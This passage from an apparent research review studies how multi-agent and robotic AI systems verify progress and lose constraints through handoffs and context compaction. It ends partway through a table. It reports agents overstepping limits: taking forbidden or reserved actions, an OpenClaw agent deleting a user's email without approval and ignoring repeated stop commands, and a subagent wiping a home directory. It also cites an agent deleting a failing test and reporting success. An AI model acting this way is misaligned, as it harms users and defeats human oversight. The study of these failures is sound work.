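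False acceptances were more common in PSP-Agent, a system that *LADDER*'s developers built. It calls programmed movements and checks their results mainly with a depth camera, and it wrongly marked 16.2 per cent of its subgoals as complete. In two of the suites, it accepted a grasp if the object had left its starting position, even if the gripper had only pushed it. The share of false completions there was about 22 per cent. In the third suite, where PSP-Agent measured how far the gripper had closed, the share was 4.6 per cent. That suite also used a different robot and different scenes, so the choice of measurement may explain only part of the difference.

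PSP-Agent's instructions tell it which source to trust when the executor's report and the image disagree. It should trust the image for an open destination such as a plate, because an object can roll off after a successful release, and the report for a bin whose inside is hidden from the camera. The instructions also warn against stopping early. In one earlier set of two-goal episodes, the arm stood still for 57 per cent of the time because the agent treated the task as finished while a third of the goals were still unmet.

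### Making a plan and keeping track of it

The developers also tested vision-language models on still images, without a robot. The best models divided 93.1 per cent of instructions into exactly the right subgoals. When models had to identify which subgoals were complete in a given image, the best score was 70.8 per cent. The gap partly reflects the scoring. The second test is stricter in one respect, because an image counts as correct only if the model is right about every subgoal.

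Models differ in the mistakes they make. Gemini 3.7 Flash correctly identified 96.6 per cent of unfinished subgoals but only 59.4 per cent of finished ones, while GPT-6 Astra identified 86.4 per cent of unfinished subgoals and 71.1 per cent of finished ones. If the orchestrator retries, a more cautious model like Gemini is often the better choice, because accepting an unfinished subgoal can mean it is never completed, whereas rejecting a finished one wastes time.

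A more accurate verdict can also take much longer. In *MotorMind*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) asked several models 80 yes-or-no questions about completion. GPT-6 Astra answered 82.5 per cent correctly and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 65 per cent; guessing would score about 50 per cent. Over the whole test, which also included questions about progress and the next action, GPT-6 Astra took 8.7 seconds per question and the Qwen model 0.28 seconds. The objects on a table can move while the slower model is still computing its answer. The results in *LADDER* do not reflect this delay, because its simulator pauses while a system computes.

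### Physical execution as the main limit

*LADDER* concludes that learned policies fail on long tasks mainly because of physical execution, and that planning is a smaller problem. Its best evidence is the simulator reference, which had the correct plan and always knew the state of the scene but completed only 29.6 per cent of the tasks. The executors spent much of their time moving aimlessly or failing to reach the object. Half of the failed episodes completed no further subgoal after the first 28 per cent of the available time, so more time would have helped little.

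Failures also accumulate faster than the single-subgoal results suggest. If every subgoal succeeded independently at the executor's single-subgoal rate, 85.4 per cent, a robot would complete five in a row about 45 per cent of the time. The simulator reference succeeded 11.1 per cent of the time, even with retries. Longer tasks put more objects on the table, and a robot can knock away one object while reaching for another.

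Programmed movements did better than learned policies. PSP-Agent, which used the same vision-language model as the learned-policy orchestrators, completed 40.1 per cent of the tasks despite many false completions. GPT-Policy completed 62.0 per cent. Its lead over PSP-Agent may come from GPT-6 Astra, choosing one movement at a time, or both. GPT-6 Astra was right about every subgoal in only 53.2 per cent of the still images, so a system can complete many tasks without reliable tracking if it looks again before each movement.

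GPT-Policy also cost about $4.02 per episode, compared with $0.045 for the version with the gripper trigger and verifier. In simulation, the systems with programmed movements also received exact depth measurements. The developers ran PSP-Agent on real robots with estimated depth, but did not run GPT-Policy on them. On one real arm, PSP-Agent completed 76.2 per cent of 84 trials with two or three subgoals. The learned executor completed 31.0 per cent with the verifier and 1.2 per cent alone.

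Planning and tracking are harder outside a single tabletop. In *When Robots Do the Chores*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) removed most of the physical difficulty by giving agents ready-made actions such as "pick" and "open". Their simulated tasks have nine goals on average and take place in homes with several rooms, where the agent has to search for objects and remember where they are. With GPT-5, an older model, their agent still met only 59 per cent of the goals and completed 16 per cent of the full tasks. Removing the component that monitors the planner and executor reduced accuracy by roughly 40 per cent. The finding that execution matters most therefore applies to short-range manipulation with learned policies, and may not hold for household work in general.

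### Choosing subgoals that the executor can complete

A planner can try to avoid subgoals that the executor can't carry out. SayCan, a system from 2022, scored each candidate subgoal on how relevant it was to the instruction and how likely the robot was to complete it, which it had learned to estimate from robot data. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to whole plans. Developers usually discard the failed attempts that people make while recording demonstrations, but the paper's system, VINE, learns from them too.

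VINE's planner starts from a written description of the objects and how they are arranged. It proposes several subgoals, predicts the scene that each would produce, and repeats this to build a tree of possible plans. It then estimates a value for each predicted scene n:

V(n) = P(the robot reaches the goal before an irrecoverable failure | n).

During training, a final success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The target for an earlier scene is a slightly reduced estimate of the next scene's value. This reduction lowers the estimates, while the training formula raises them by penalising underestimates more than overestimates. The values are therefore more useful for ranking plans than as exact probabilities.

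In simulation, Park and colleagues compared the full system, VINE, with a version that used the same plan search but had no failure data. Failure data raised success from 50.0 to 61.1 per cent at inserting plugs and from 66.3 to 75.2 per cent at packing a drawer. The gains were larger in unfamiliar variants of the tasks, where success rose from 28.9 to 42.2 per cent for plugs and from 52.5 to 67.5 per cent for the drawer. In one example, when a bowl blocked the drawer, VINE moved it first, while two of the other systems tried to put the object in anyway and caused collisions. On four standard pick-and-place tasks, however, VINE averaged only 40.6 per cent, compared with 38.9 per cent for a fine-tuned π0 model without a separate planner.

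These estimates predict whether a subgoal will succeed, so the planner still needs a way to detect whether it did. VINE's executor has a separate output that estimates the probability that the current subgoal is complete, and the system moves on when this probability passes a threshold. But the executor learned only from successful demonstrations, which include no failed attempts that looked finished. VINE also builds its tree before the robot moves, so later changes in the scene can invalidate the plan.

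### Reports from the executor

An executor that can describe its own attempt can give the planner information that is hard to recover from a final image. *RobotUse* (Lee, Baek and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a main agent passes a subgoal and its constraints to a subagent. Both agents use the same model, but each has its own context. The subagent chooses grasp points and gripper positions on the camera images, and conventional software calculates the movements. The subagent returns when the subgoal is complete or when it cannot continue without a change to the subgoal or its constraints.

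The subagent's report contains the outcome and the reason for it, a current image, the choices the subagent made and revised, and any unresolved problems. This lets the main agent respond to the cause of a failure. If the gripper missed the carrot, another attempt may work. If a bowl blocks every path to the plate, the main agent can have the subagent move the bowl first.

RobotUse completed 54 of 120 episodes. A single agent that did all the work in one conversation completed 49 and used 4.9 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The difference in token use is clear, but the difference of five episodes could easily be due to chance. The single agent also had neither the report nor the division of labour, so the comparison does not isolate the report's effect. To do that, an experimenter would have to keep the subagent and shorten its report to "done" or "failed".

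Lee and colleagues also let the system revise its written guidance after each round of tasks. Two revisions dealt with false completions. The agent had declared a stack of cubes dismantled while some were still in place, and it had mistaken closing the gripper for turning an object. The new guidance was to check the original location and to confirm the object's orientation by looking. With all the revisions, including several unrelated ones, successes rose from 19 to 22 out of 40. The component that revises the guidance reads only the main agent's side of the record, so an error in a subagent's report can also affect later tasks.

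MotorMind treats the executor's report as a claim to check. Its planner attaches a success criterion to every subgoal. For picking up an object, the criterion is evidence that the gripper is holding it. The executor's signal that it has finished only starts an assessment. The control software records how far the arm actually moved, so an intended movement does not count as a completed one. A measured loss of grip can decide the outcome before any model gives a verdict. Otherwise, the verifier compares the scene before and after the attempt. Its instructions include the executor's claim and state that it need not agree.

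A separate monitor checks new images while the robot is moving and can cancel queued movements. For example, if the robot has grasped the wrong object, the monitor can stop it from placing that object. The system discards any alert that arrives after the attempt has ended, because a late alert could interrupt the next subgoal by mistake.

Li and colleagues removed these parts one at a time to measure what each contributed. On standard simulated tasks, success fell from 66.7 to 36.7 per cent without replanning and to 60.0 per cent without the verifier. The drop without the verifier is at most four episodes, too few to show that the verifier helps. The large effect of replanning contrasts with VoLo's results in *LADDER*. This may be because MotorMind's executor is a general vision-language model that can try a different movement when the plan changes, whereas VoLo's was a fixed learned policy.

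Premature claims of completion remained a major source of failure in MotorMind. The same model serves as both executor and verifier, so a scene that misleads one may also mislead the other, even though each role gets different instructions and information.

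## How a requirement turns into advice when one agent briefs another

Language-model agents usually brief one another in prose, and rewording a requirement can make it sound optional even when the new text still mentions its subject. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, by Yiheng Sun and colleagues, gives an example. An agent has to send out a redacted vendor summary before a deadline. Company policy requires a security review before anyone shares one externally, and nobody has approved this one. A reviewing model marks the missing approval as a blocker. The model that writes the handoff record also mentions the approval, but describes it as a formality that can be completed afterwards and should not hold up the deadline. The executor acknowledges that the approval is missing and requests the send action anyway.

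In terms of Moses's principle, this executor knows that the approval is missing but not that sending requires it, because the handoff record contradicts that requirement. Searching the record for the word "approval" would not reveal the fault. Sun and colleagues therefore distinguish semantic availability, where the information is still in the record, from operational preservation, where the record still makes the action conditional on resolving the problem.

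Small changes in wording may matter because of how language models recognise duties. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that models infer obligation largely from words such as "must" and "have to". When these were replaced with verbs like "recommend" or "consider", the models often inferred much less obligation, even where the duty was genuine.

### The four parts of a binding constraint

Sun and colleagues divide a binding constraint into four parts. The stop status marks the action as currently forbidden. The prerequisite is what has to happen first, here the security approval. The responsible authority is whoever can grant it, and the fallback is what the executor may do in the meantime, such as requesting approval. A short record can contain all four: "Do not send until the security team approves; ask them now."

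Their main experiment had 1,296 episodes with six model configurations. In each episode, a reviewer with access to the full policy identified the blocker, a second model call wrote the handoff record, and an executor chose from a short list of actions. The reviewer was right every time and the permissions never changed, so any loss happened after the problem had come to light. In 336 control episodes, the record carried the blocker forward directly. The others used five kinds of transformation:

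- Compression shortens the record, sometimes over several simulated handoffs. In one case, an approval for a ticket came to cover a copy of the ticket, because the summary omitted that the approval was not transferable.
- Plan assimilation puts a plan or deadline ahead of the blocker, which then looks like an adjustment to work already under way.
- Convergence repeats that the risk is low until the objection disappears into an apparent consensus.
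- Ownership deferral passes the unresolved approval downstream as a check that no one in particular has to make.
- Precedent substitution offers a similar earlier case in place of current approval.

A constraint counted as deactivated if the record demoted it to a caveat, deferred it, or left out parts that the executor needed. The control episodes produced no deactivations and no forbidden actions. The main results for the transformations were:

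| Transformation | Episodes | Constraint deactivated (%) | Fallback lost (%) | Forbidden action (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership deferral | 120 | 76.7 | – | 60.8 |
| Precedent substitution | 120 | 38.3 | – | 24.2 |
| Consensus framing | 120 | 35.0 | – | 25.0 |
| Deadline placed first | 120 | 34.2 | – | 28.3 |
| Multihop compression | 72 | 97.2 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| Repeated low-risk framing | 72 | 76.4 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
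| Plan assimilation | 72 | 65.3 | 34.7 | 29.2 |
| Compression with a preserved format | 72 | 27.8 | 2.8 | 0.0 |

Multihop compression damaged more records than ownership deferral but led to about half as many forbidden actions, probably because the two damage records differently. Repeated summarising usually removed the stop status and the responsible authority, but nearly half of the records still contained the fallback, so the executor still had a safe option. Ownership deferral could leave a note that looked like authorisation and a vague duty to check. The executor's instructions were to treat caveats as non-blocking, so it often went ahead.

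In the conditions where Sun and colleagues reported loss of the fallback separately, it predicted forbidden actions better than deactivation of the constraint did. In one further condition, half of the records had deactivated the constraint but all kept the fallback, and the executor took a forbidden action in only 1.4 per cent of episodes. This pattern comes from five conditions, and there are no separate fallback figures for ownership deferral.

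Damage can also build up before it affects any action. In a smaller comparison of compression methods, with 48 episodes per method, a light summary deactivated a quarter of the constraints but caused no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff deactivated all of them, and the executor took the forbidden action in 54.2 per cent of episodes. With heavier compression, the rate of forbidden actions reached 83.3 per cent, although the deactivation rate was already 100 per cent. The heavier methods also mentioned a consensus to deliver, so the increase is not due to compression alone.

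### Repairing the record and restraining the executor

Sun and colleagues tested repairs by running each of 64 records, nearly all damaged, through two executor set-ups. Without repair, the executors recognised the blocker in 6.2 per cent of runs and took the forbidden action in 85.2 per cent. With all four parts restored to the record, recognition rose to 99.2 per cent and forbidden actions fell to zero.

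The parts differed greatly in their effect. In a separate test with newly written records, the executor took the forbidden action in 81.2 per cent of episodes without repair. Restoring only the prerequisite reduced this to 73.4 per cent, so naming the missing approval did little. Restoring only the authority reduced it to 21.9 per cent, only the fallback to 10.9 per cent, and only the stop status to zero. An executor given only the stop status will avoid the forbidden action, but it may lack information about whom to ask for approval.

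The other remedy left the 64 records as they were and changed the executor's instructions. A mild instruction to check for visible authorisation cut forbidden actions from 85.2 to 1.6 per cent, and three stricter versions cut them to zero. But 95.3 per cent of the records still had a deactivated constraint, so a developer who looked only at the final actions would wrongly conclude that the handoff had worked. A different executor working from the same record without the authorisation check could still take a forbidden action.

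The experiment shows what effects these transformations can have but not how common they are, because Sun and colleagues set up each condition to produce a particular kind of pressure or rewriting. The tasks were also synthetic, with fixed permissions, and in the multihop episodes a single model response simulated the whole series of handoffs.

The executor also had instructions to treat the record as authoritative and could not see the underlying policy. An agent that could look up the policy might catch some of the errors. The executor's instructions also required a safe fallback whenever the record contained an explicit blocker, which helps explain why the repairs worked so well. Restoring the fallback did more than supply a missing fact, because it also replaced the record's recommended action.

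Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek V4 Pro in thinking mode took forbidden actions in 58.3 per cent of episodes, while GPT-5.4-mini took none, even though 22.7 per cent of its episodes had a deactivated constraint. The measurement of deactivation is fairly reliable. Five other models judged 240 records without knowing how each was produced or what the executor did. By majority vote, they found the constraint deactivated in 90 per cent of the altered or partly repaired records and in 2 per cent of the preserved ones.

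### Constraint drift in ordinary delegation

Other researchers call this loss constraint drift. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a safety-critical constraint losing "operational force" while a system works. A constraint has this force if it is available when an agent acts, is tied to the authority the agent acts under, can be checked against the action's effects, and leaves enough evidence to reconstruct the decision afterwards.

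One account describes five overlapping forms of drift, with examples from coding agents. In memory drift, "do not delete outside auth" becomes "clean up irrelevant files". In authority drift, permission to inspect a configuration becomes permission to edit it. In information-flow drift, a secret key ends up in an internal message. In accountability drift, the log shows a deletion but no evidence that anyone authorised it. In utility-induced drift, an agent weakens a constraint to succeed at its task, for instance by deleting a failing test and reporting success.

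*MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents overstep such limits when nobody pressures them to. Each of its 600 simulated office tasks combines required work with actions the user has reserved for later approval. For example, an agent must check pending vendor payments and draft a batch but may not issue a payment, although it has the tools for both.

On average across five models, a single agent took a reserved action in 0.4 per cent of tasks, networks of equal agents in 0.7 per cent, and hierarchies of supervisors and workers in 11.7 per cent. In hierarchies, the rate rose from 2.7 per cent with one layer of supervisors to 19.8 per cent with three. The hierarchies also finished more of the required tasks (97.1 per cent) than the networks did (86.1 per cent). At every depth, more than 70 per cent of the losses happened at the first handoff. Deeper hierarchies also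 had more handoffs and tool calls, so Xu and colleagues could not isolate the effect of depth.

A weakened briefing can't explain all of these actions. In the deepest hierarchy, Qwen3.7 Plus took a reserved action in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the model that judged the handoffs found a weakened or missing constraint in only 1.3 per cent. If that judgement is right, the executor usually received the constraint intact and overstepped it anyway. The judge caught 83 per cent of the losses in a sample labelled by people, so the ones it missed are unlikely to account for so large a gap.

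The best evidence that the briefing matters comes from a comparison of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller, cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano. These are averages over four hierarchies:

| Lead agent | Executors | Constraint weakened or lost (%) | Reserved action taken (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.5 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.4 Nano | 50.9 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Nano | 1.7 | 9.4 |

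When Sol led, it lost the constraint in about half of the tasks. Sol executors rarely overstepped as a result, but Nano executors often did, more than twice as often as under a Nano lead. The stronger lead therefore made the system less safe, which testing Sol alone would not have revealed.

Xu and colleagues also cite a real incident from July 2026, in which a subagent running on Sol deleted most of a user's home directory while cleaning up one project. This is weak evidence for constraint drift. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI said the model had tried to overwrite a variable for a temporary directory and wiped the home directory by mistake.

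Most losses happen in the first briefing, so a system can go back to the user's request instead of relying on later briefings. Xu and colleagues had a separate model turn the original request into a rule for every tool, then checked each tool call against those rules. Reserved actions became less common in all six model configurations, and task completion changed by at most 4.5 points. The simulated user approved every request for confirmation, which may have helped keep completion high.

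The alternative was to pass the rules from agent to agent, letting each agent narrow them but not widen them. This stopped all reserved actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5 per cent of the calls the task required, and completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. The delegating agents could not foresee what later steps would need, so they narrowed the rules too far.

Drift can also be invisible in the final answer. Li and colleagues reanalysed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a benchmark of privacy leaks in multi-agent systems. Private information leaked in 27.2 per cent of final outputs and 68.8 per cent of internal messages. Filtering only the final output cut leaks there to 2.9 per cent but left internal leaks unchanged. Checking every message and memory entry as well cut internal leaks to 4.6 per cent. The filtering was applied to recordings, so it is unknown how the agents would have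 coped without the removed information.

Li and colleagues propose storing critical constraints outside the agents' conversation, each with a version, a scope and a test that a program runs before any critical action. They concede that an instruction such as "be careful with this data" is hard to turn into a test, and would leave such cases to written policy or human review.

### Whether a stricter format helps

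A more modest change is to have the orchestrator write constraints in a fixed format. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) tested whether 72 markers that limit how an agent may use a fact survive a handoff. Some markers restrict or forbid the fact's disclosure, and others mark it as unconfirmed or attribute it to a private source. According to *Signed but Not Safe* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which summarises the results, handoff summaries kept the facts but dropped these markers. Making the constraints explicit reduced privacy leaks, but a typed format did not reliably do better than free text.

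Chen and colleagues found much the same with Qwen3-8B, a small model, on synthetic tasks whose requirements a program could check exactly. With no attacker present, the final decision violated a requirement in 62.5 per cent of runs with free-text handoffs and 56.2 per cent with structured ones. They then had the orchestrator quote each requirement word for word and add a formula, and a program checked the final decision against the list. Violations fell to 14.6 per cent, but the share of correct decisions was 43.8 per cent, the same as with structured handoffs. Violations fell because the system now declined to decide in 39.6 per cent of runs.

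When Chen and colleagues supplied a perfect list of requirements, there were no violations. The errors that remained when the orchestrator wrote its own list therefore came from its first reading of the request, and later checks against that list cannot correct them. The checked list also did not help every model. With gpt-oss-20b, violations were 2.8 per cent with the plain structured handoff and 11.1 per cent with the checked list, although Chen and colleagues did not test that difference statistically.

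An agent can also write down requirements that never existed. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, studied summaries that agents write for their own later use. Two open-weight models invented restrictions in 1.2 and 2.4 per cent of summaries, and false permissions in 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. One summary treated an approval as valid after the approver had withdrawn it. In the main planned test, the invented restrictions had no significant effect on what the agent did next. A vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," made invented restrictions more common. Replacing it with a sentence about where requirements come from cut their rate from 5.0 to 1.8 per cent on one set of tasks.

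### A lost field name

A briefing can weaken a constraint without dropping it, but an exact field name is either present or absent. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) uses such a name to measure handoff losses directly. The benchmark tests whether a model can build a working AI agent for a business. An orchestrator interviews a simulated client and delegates the programming to a coding subagent, which sees only what the orchestrator writes to it and the files in the workspace. The orchestrator's instructions specify that attached documents arrive in a field called "file_data".

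While building a tool to review contracts, Claude Opus 4.8, acting as orchestrator, told the subagent that the document text was "whatever is in the input". The subagent guessed at field names such as "content" and "data", so the finished tool never read the contracts.

Srivastava and colleagues sorted such failures by where the information went missing. They recorded an elicitation gap if the orchestrator never obtained the information, a handoff loss if the orchestrator had it but left it out of every briefing, and an implementation error if the subagent received it and still got the code wrong. They also recorded an implementation error when a detail reached the subagent only after it had written the code, so the true number of handoff losses may be higher than their count.

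Handoff losses affected 29 of 292 builds, and all 29 involved the attachment field. Of these, 24 were builds of the contract review tool. Builds of that tool scored 0.18 on average when the field name was lost and 0.44 otherwise. Of the 25 failures that involved the required response fields, 19 were elicitation gaps and 6 were implementation errors.

Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 never lost the field in 18 relevant builds each. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each lost it in 4, and the weaker models in 6 to 8. Overall ability does not fully explain the pattern, because Opus 4.8 scored higher than Kimi K3 on the full benchmark. The result also differs from *MasDrift*, where the strongest lead lost constraints most often. One possible reason is that a tool fails without the right field name, while an agent can finish its task without a prohibition. This is only a conjecture, because the two studies used different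 models and tasks.

Srivastava and colleagues plan to give the subagent the interface specification as a file, so it no longer depends on the orchestrator's paraphrase. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Opus 5 never failed to read attachments in their makers' coding tools, where the agent that writes the code also reads the specification.

Even an accurate written requirement can have no effect if the system lacks the means to carry it out. In a banking build, Opus 4.8 wrote a policy describing how customers could do certain things themselves, but left out the tool that let them do so. In one test conversation, the finished agent verified the customer's identity and recognised the type of card dispute. But it could not retrieve the transaction or let the customer look up the card's last four digits, so it transferred the customer without filing the dispute.

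## What is lost when work is passed on through summaries

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. Her request ended with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting email anyway. According to Yue, the size of her inbox had triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process.

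Compaction replaces an agent's earlier history with a summary when the history is about to outgrow the context window. This is a handoff even if the same model continues the work, because the model then has only the summary and perhaps some recent messages. In Moses's terms, its local state has changed, and it no longer knows anything that depended on the missing text. The same happens when an agent stops work and leaves a note for a successor. A summary may omit a requirement altogether, rather than reword it as advice as a briefing between agents might.

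### What is known about the deleted email

Yue was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Tom's Hardware reports that it was already archiving old email from other accounts when she added the new inbox. According to Willison, her screenshot shows the agent preparing to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Yue asked what it was doing, then told it three times to stop. It kept going until she ran to the computer and killed the processes.

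The screenshot supports her account of the deletions and of her attempts to stop them. Her explanation of the cause has much less support, as it rests on her own diagnosis. The coverage does not include the summary the agent was working from. TechCrunch wrote in *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* that it could not independently verify what had happened. Two public databases list the case but add no evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) relies on one news article, and the text of the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is AI-generated.

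Yue was less certain in her later replies. Fortune (2026) reports that she called the episode a "rookie mistake" because she had tested the agent only on a small inbox. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files. She thought she might have missed one but had not worked that out.

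The agent's own explanation doesn't show whether compaction had removed Yue's instruction not to act without approval. Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quotes it as answering "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But Yue had just asked whether it remembered the instruction, so her question had put the rule back into its context. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent carried on after she told it to stop, since those messages were new.

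OpenClaw's current documentation page, *Compaction*, describes a safeguard against this kind of loss in which the summary includes a copy of the user's active request, even through repeated compactions. The full conversation stays on disk, but the model no longer receives it. According to the page, older details and pending requests can still be lost when they do not fit.

### Tests of the same failure

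Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around Yue's case. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, tools to list, read and delete email. They asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. Once the history passed 100,000 tokens, the system compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message, such as "continue", that prompted it to go on but did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted email without approval afterwards.

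The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of 100 sessions. The agent deleted messages in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where the instruction was missing. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Those 13 may have remained because some summaries also misstated the task. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional and spam email, and the agent deleted ten messages.

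The agent was at different stages of the task before and after compaction, so the prompt to continue could account for part of the difference. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, avoided this problem by making the same request with and without compaction. In each of nine tasks, the conversation included a policy, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request for something that would break it. A program checked the agent's final action. With the full history, none of the seven models broke the policy. After one compaction, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs. When no policy was given, they took the prohibited action in 47 per cent. Chen's summaries had a tight word limit, which makes omissions more likely.

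Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the acting model broke the policy, with 15 runs for each combination:

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM broke the policy in 7 per cent of runs with its own summaries but in 53 per cent with DeepSeek's, so testing GLM alone would mislead readers about how safely it acts on another model's summaries. With DeepSeek's summaries, the rate varied from 33 to 93 per cent depending on which model acted. Chen's conclusion that the outcome depends on the summariser and not on the agent is therefore stronger than the table supports.

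The violation rate also depended on where the policy was stored. It rose by 33 to 50 percentage points when the policy came from a user's standing instruction, a stored memory or a tool's output, but did not rise when Chen put the policy in the system message, which many frameworks do not compact.

### Keeping constraints out of the summary

Wang and colleagues measured the loss more broadly using "side constraints", their term for user instructions that limit how an agent does a task without being part of its goal. They inserted 15 of these into long histories of chat, tool use and web research. On average, 17 per cent survived compaction. A simple method that keeps only the five latest turns retained almost none. GPT-5.4-mini retained between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the setting.

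Emphasising a constraint helps a little. With one summariser on the tool-use histories, adding the words "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9.1 to 22.0 per cent. The length of the history had a larger effect, and retention in the same setting reached about 90 per cent when the history was only 10,000 tokens.

To keep constraints from being lost, Wang and colleagues store them separately. A small language model reads each user message and copies any constraint it finds into a list, which the system attaches to every summary. This kept between 90 and 95 per cent of the constraints. They also asked a model what it would do next, offering one option that respected the constraint and one that did not. With ordinary summaries, the model chose the right option about 54 per cent of the time, little better than guessing. With the list attached, it did so at least 93 per cent of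 the time.

The extractor reads only user messages, so it is fast, taking at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens. But it will miss a policy that reaches the agent through a stored memory or a tool's output, two of the routes that Chen found vulnerable. Keeping a constraint also doesn't guarantee that the agent will obey it, since in the 13 sessions described above, deletions occurred even after a reminder.

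### Why benchmarks miss the loss

Summaries of real coding sessions drop fewer constraints than these tests suggest. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 recorded sessions between people and coding agents, each with at least one compaction. One language model extracted 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another checked whether the next summary contained them. The summaries had dropped 19 per cent of the constraints, or 24.5 per cent according to a different judge.

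The summaries dropped 6.2 per cent of feature requirements, which describe what to build. They dropped 35.9 per cent of process instructions, which describe how to work, and 36.8 per cent of scope exclusions, which name things the agent should leave alone.

Part of the gap between this study and Wang and colleagues' comes from what each counted. Feature requirements made up more than a third of the 269 constraints in this study, whereas Wang and colleagues counted side constraints, which by definition exclude the goal of the task. They also inserted most of their constraints into unrelated histories, while a real user's instructions usually concern the work in progress. The two studies also used different models to write the summaries. A retention rate measured in one system is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another.

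An agent that has forgotten a feature requirement can often recover it from the files it has written. A scope exclusion such as "don't touch the login module" leaves no trace in those files, because obeying it means leaving the module unchanged. Most benchmarks set one fixed goal, have no user who adds instructions along the way, and score the finished product, so an agent can lose every instruction about how to work and still get full marks.

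Salle and colleagues forced agents to compact their context, replacing it with a summary, much earlier than usual. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed on three long benchmarks. But the score of an older model, GPT-5.3-Codex, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on PaperBench, where agents reproduce machine-learning papers.

Summaries dropped rules even where scores held up. In ProgramBench, agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, and the task forbids copying the original, using the internet and submitting work that is not original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the summarising prompt explicitly asked for lasting constraints. Each summary builds on the one before, so a dropped rule rarely returns. Some of the increase may come from differences between models, since only runs that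 summarise often reach a thirtieth summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex both summarised often and omitted the most rules.

Salle and colleagues could not tell whether the missing rules led to cheating, because the agents that cheated had started doing so before the first compaction. In Chen's experiment, however, violations rose with repeated compaction, from zero to 78 per cent over four rounds.

### Knowledge that the agent has to work out

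A list of constraints preserves only what somebody has already stated. Agents also learn things as they work, for instance that a build fails unless two settings match. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much of this knowledge a short note conveys.

Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules that the agent has to discover by trial and error. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. Two of the lamps indicate how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation, and the other completes it if the dials are right and the agent has made one further move. If the agent takes too long, everything stops. Each attempt, or life, ends when the agent reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a fatal rule, and is scored from 0 to 5 for progress. The layout and starting values change between lives but the rules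 don't, so a note is useful only if it contains a general rule.

Every world also has a note by its designer that states all the rules in at most 300 characters. The model Liu used to select the worlds reached the goal in 95.8 per cent of lives with this note and 0.6 per cent without it. The rules therefore fit in the available space, and a model that knows them can use them.

Liu then compared six conditions. Solo and Oracle are single lives that mark the two ends of the scale, and the others are sequences of eight lives:

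| Condition | What the player starts with | What the writer of the next note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Relay | A 300-character note | The previous note and the writer's own life |
| Compaction relay | A 300-character note | The same, plus the full record of all earlier lives |
| Record relay | The full record of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Its own complete history, as one continuing agent | No note |
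| Oracle | The designer's note | No note |

All six models did worse in Relay, where a chain of agents passed on notes, than in Memory, where a single agent kept its own history. Over the last four lives, GPT-6.1 Sol, for example, averaged 3.77 marks and reached the goal 57 per cent of the time in Relay, compared with 4.41 marks and 74 per cent in Memory. By the eighth life, a chain had got about as far as a single agent gets in two and a half to four lives. Depending on the model, between 19 and 48 per cent of what an agent gains from its own history was lost when work was passed on through notes.

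Relay and Memory differ in three ways at once. Relay changes the agent, cuts the past to 300 characters, and does so again after every life. The other conditions separate these effects. If M, F, C and R are the average marks in Memory, Record relay, Compaction relay and Relay, then

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R).

M − F measures the loss from changing the agent, because both conditions keep the whole record and only the agent differs. F − C measures the loss from compressing the record once, because the next agent gets 300 characters instead of the record, written by an agent that has read everything. C − R measures the loss from compressing repeatedly, because the notes are equally short and only the writer's sources differ.

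Liu ran all four sequences with three models, each on the ten worlds where that model's loss was largest. These are the losses in marks:

| Model | Total loss | Changing the agent | Compressing once | Compressing repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
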